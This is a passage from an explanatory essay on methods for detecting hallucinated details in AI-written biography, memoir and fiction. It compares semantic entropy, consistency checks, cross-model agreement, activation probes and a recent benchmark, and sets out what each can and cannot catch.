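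The score also depends on how the program groups the answers. If all ten of the novelist's samples are different worries about money, a program that groups them by emotion will give a score of zero, and one that groups them by what the founder is worried about may give 2.30. "Paris" and "the French capital" are clearly the same answer, but there is no equally clear rule for deciding whether two thoughts are the same.

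Other methods treat consistency as a sign of reliability too. SelfCheckGPT, also from 2023, checks whether further samples support or contradict the original text. RoleFact's vote on a character's statements and the rewriting test that flagged metaphors in science stories rely on the same assumption. But a model can repeat the same error, as in Renze's generated memoir, where several entries mention her having children although she has none.

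### Applying the method to a whole chapter

A chapter contains too many claims for a program to check it by generating it again and comparing the versions. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) adapts semantic entropy by cutting a text off just before a name, date or other detail. The model then writes ten continuations from that point, and the program groups them by meaning.

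The resulting score reflects how many options the model had at that point in the text. If a biography breaks off at "The night before the launch she", the ten continuations might have her calling her sister, eating cold noodles or checking the servers. The score would be high whether the published sentence was true or false.

Each continuation also depends on everything the model has already written. Once the granddaughter's chapter has introduced the older worker, all ten continuations may treat her as a real person. *PARALLAX* (2026), a study of hallucination detectors, cites earlier research showing that hallucinations can carry over into later text in this way. Semantic entropy might flag the worker when she first appears, but would become less likely to do so as the chapter went on.

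### When models agree about a story nobody has told

Consulting a second model may be no safer than asking the first one again, because the second may agree with something the first made up. In *Shared Imagination*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested how often this happens among 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3 families.

In the creative writing test, one model had to imagine a story with an intricate plot but not write it down. It then wrote a multiple-choice question about a detail of the story and marked one of four answers as correct. Another model, or the same one in a new session, had to answer without any information about the story. One question was about the message hidden in an antique locket that Sarah found in the basement. The choices were map coordinates, an old photograph, a secret code and a heartfelt apology, and the marked answer was the secret code.

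The models averaged 54% correct answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. When the first model wrote a short story before asking its question, the average was 58%, although the answering model still didn't see the story. These figures leave out the roughly 16% of questions that the models declined to answer. Counting those as wrong would lower the 54% to about 45%, still well above chance.

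One of the published questions asks why a character named Sophia was secretly reading Lucy's diary. The choices include plagiarism, a search for incriminating evidence and a wish to understand Lucy's feelings. The question concerns a hidden motive, which is close to inner monologue. Zhou and colleagues don't report separate results for motives, so it is unclear whether models agree more about characters' thoughts or about physical details such as what is in a locket.

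The multiple-choice format may exaggerate the agreement. The answering model only had to pick the secret code from a list, which is easier than inventing the same detail. The model that wrote the question also wrote the wrong answers and may have made them less convincing than the right one. Models did especially well on questions written by themselves or by models from the same family.

Zhou and colleagues looked for such clues in a larger test with questions about made-up academic concepts. The average score was also 54% when the model wrote only a question, but it rose to 86% when the model first wrote a paragraph about the concept. The correct answer was the longest in most of the questions written after a paragraph, but always choosing the longest answer scored lower than the models did. Three researchers who tried to guess the answers also did much worse than the models. Most models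 from before ChatGPT scored close to chance. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the newer models agree because of their training text, but they did not test this.

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may agree more or less often. But the experiment shows why agreement between models isn't evidence of truth. Sarah's locket never existed, so no model could have known what was in it. If a biographer asks three models what the founder was thinking and all three mention her father's shop, the answers may just reflect similar stories in their training text. Matching accounts from three friends who had spoken to her separately would be much better evidence.

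### Probes that read internal activations

As a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from these numbers, such as whether the model is making up a name.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to find hallucinated entities, mainly people, organisations, places, dates, quantities and citations. They first had several open-weight models write long answers to factual prompts, including questions about famous people, research topics and court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities, searched the web for each one and labelled it "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". The researchers counted entities with either of the last two labels as hallucinated.

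The researchers checked the labels in two ways. A person who independently checked 50 entities agreed with Claude on 84% of them. The researchers also planted 904 errors in passages based on Wikipedia. The labelling procedure caught 80.6% of the errors but also wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

The simplest version is a linear probe, which calculates a score for each token $i$ from its activations $\mathbf{h}_i$:

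$$p_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b)$$

Training sets the weights $\mathbf{w}$ and the constant $b$, and the function $\sigma$ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because often only part of an entity is wrong. In "born in 2002", for example, only the last two digits may be wrong. A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model. This improves detection but can change what the model writes, so Obeso and colleagues recommend a training penalty that keeps the changes small.

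The table shows results for Llama-3.3-70B. They are given as AUC, the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen hallucinated item higher than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.50, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

| Method | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
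| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes clearly did better than either kind of entropy on long texts. The trivia scores are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly in all five attempts or in none. The mathematics result is more surprising, since the probes weren't trained on mathematical errors.

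The best probe, which used LoRA, caught 72% of the hallucinated entities in long factual answers at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, in a chapter with 80 correct entities and 20 invented ones, it would find about 14 of the invented entities and wrongly flag 8 of the correct ones, which would still leave an editor with a lot of work. Obeso and colleagues say their probes are not yet reliable enough for practical use.

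Probes trained on one model also worked well on text from others, usually with an AUC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. An editor could therefore check a chapter from a closed commercial model by running it through an open model with a probe. But the probes did worse on text from larger models, and Obeso and colleagues suggest a smaller model may lack the knowledge to recognise some correct statements.

### What a probe might do with thoughts and scenes

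No published study seems to have tested such probes on fiction or memoir, so their behaviour there must be inferred from how they were trained.

A probe for entities would probably miss many invented thoughts, such as "She lay awake, thinking of her father's failed shop", which contains no name, number or date. Early in training, every token outside a labelled entity also counts as not hallucinated, so the probe learns to give such text a low score.

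A probe might also miss grounded drift. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to errors that falsely connect real things. A false scene in Evernote's office, for example, contains no invented company for a probe to find. But the probes sometimes react to longer phrases. In one legal text, a probe flagged the invented detail "at his residence in San Diego", so it might catch a scene that includes a suspiciously exact place or time.

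In a novel, the probe might make the opposite mistake and flag the whole cast as hallucinated. Its training labels counted unsupported names as hallucinated, and a web search would find no support for most of the characters. But the activations may look different when a model is openly writing fiction, and the probe might then flag nobody.

True private facts are a further problem. If the granddaughter supplies her grandmother's name and the year she started at the mill, both may be correct but impossible to find online. Claude would have labelled them "Insufficient Information", and they would have counted as hallucinations in training. A probe trained this way might flag both facts but not the older worker, who has no name. Because the labels also merge unverified claims with false ones, the granddaughter can't tell from a high score which kind she has.

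For adaptations, a probe trained to compare text with a source in the prompt would be a better choice. *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025) describes such training data. GPT-4.1-mini replaced a sentence in an article's summary with one that seemed relevant but contained a made-up factual detail. It also wrote the factual sentences used for comparison, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising GPT-4.1-mini's style.

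However, a sentence that a model invents on request may differ from one it invents by accident. A detector could learn to recognise the deliberate kind and fail on ordinary drafts. The model was also asked to invent factual details, not feelings, so a probe trained on these examples might catch an invented co-author in a science story but miss an invented feeling, such as the scientist's dread.

Some researchers have also tried to correct a model by shifting its activations in the direction that a probe associates with truth. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) tests this on seven models, and its title indicates that detection succeeded but correction did not. In a biography, shifting the activations cannot supply information about the founder's thoughts that the model never received.

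### A benchmark without creative writing

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison of these methods. It tests 16 detectors on 17 datasets, using the same generated answers for each detector. The tasks include question answering, summarising, mathematics, science, programming, using software tools and understanding several languages. None involves writing fiction or memoir, or playing a character.

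The closest tasks are summarizing news articles and answering questions from retrieved documents, because both have a source the text should follow. The table shows the range of AUC scores across the four models in the main comparison.

| Method | Summaries | Answers from documents |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.52–0.56 | 0.51–0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, version that tests for contradiction | 0.59–0.70 | 0.61–0.71 |
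| Perplexity | 0.54–0.64 | 0.62–0.74 |
| SAPLMA, a probe trained on labelled examples | 0.57–0.67 | 0.70–0.78 |
| MIND, a probe trained without such labels | 0.59–0.67 | 0.63–0.84 |

No detector scored above 0.70 on summaries with any of the four models, and semantic entropy was barely better than guessing. Semantic entropy also did poorly on answers from documents. *PARALLAX* reports near-chance results on the same dataset, RAGTruth, for methods that rely on extra samples. The SelfCheckGPT results are somewhat better, so repeated samples may still contain useful information if a program compares them in the right way.

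The weakest scores may be too high. None of the more than 500 scores in the main comparison is below 0.50, the score expected from guessing, although a poor detector should sometimes fall slightly below it. The researchers may have reversed the output of detectors that did worse than guessing. Doing so would require knowing the right answers, which an editor with a new manuscript would not have.

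*OpenHalDet* used GPT-4o-mini to give each response a single label: correct, hallucinated or a refusal. One label is reasonable for a short answer, but for a chapter it would not show where an invented thought appears.

Researchers could test these signals on creative writing without establishing what really happened. They could give a model notes about a life, have it write a chapter, and ask people to mark every detail as supplied by the notes, implied by them or added by the model. They could then measure whether entropy, repeated samples or a probe identified the additions. In the granddaughter's chapter, the older worker should be marked "added", whether or not someone like her worked at the mill in 1931.
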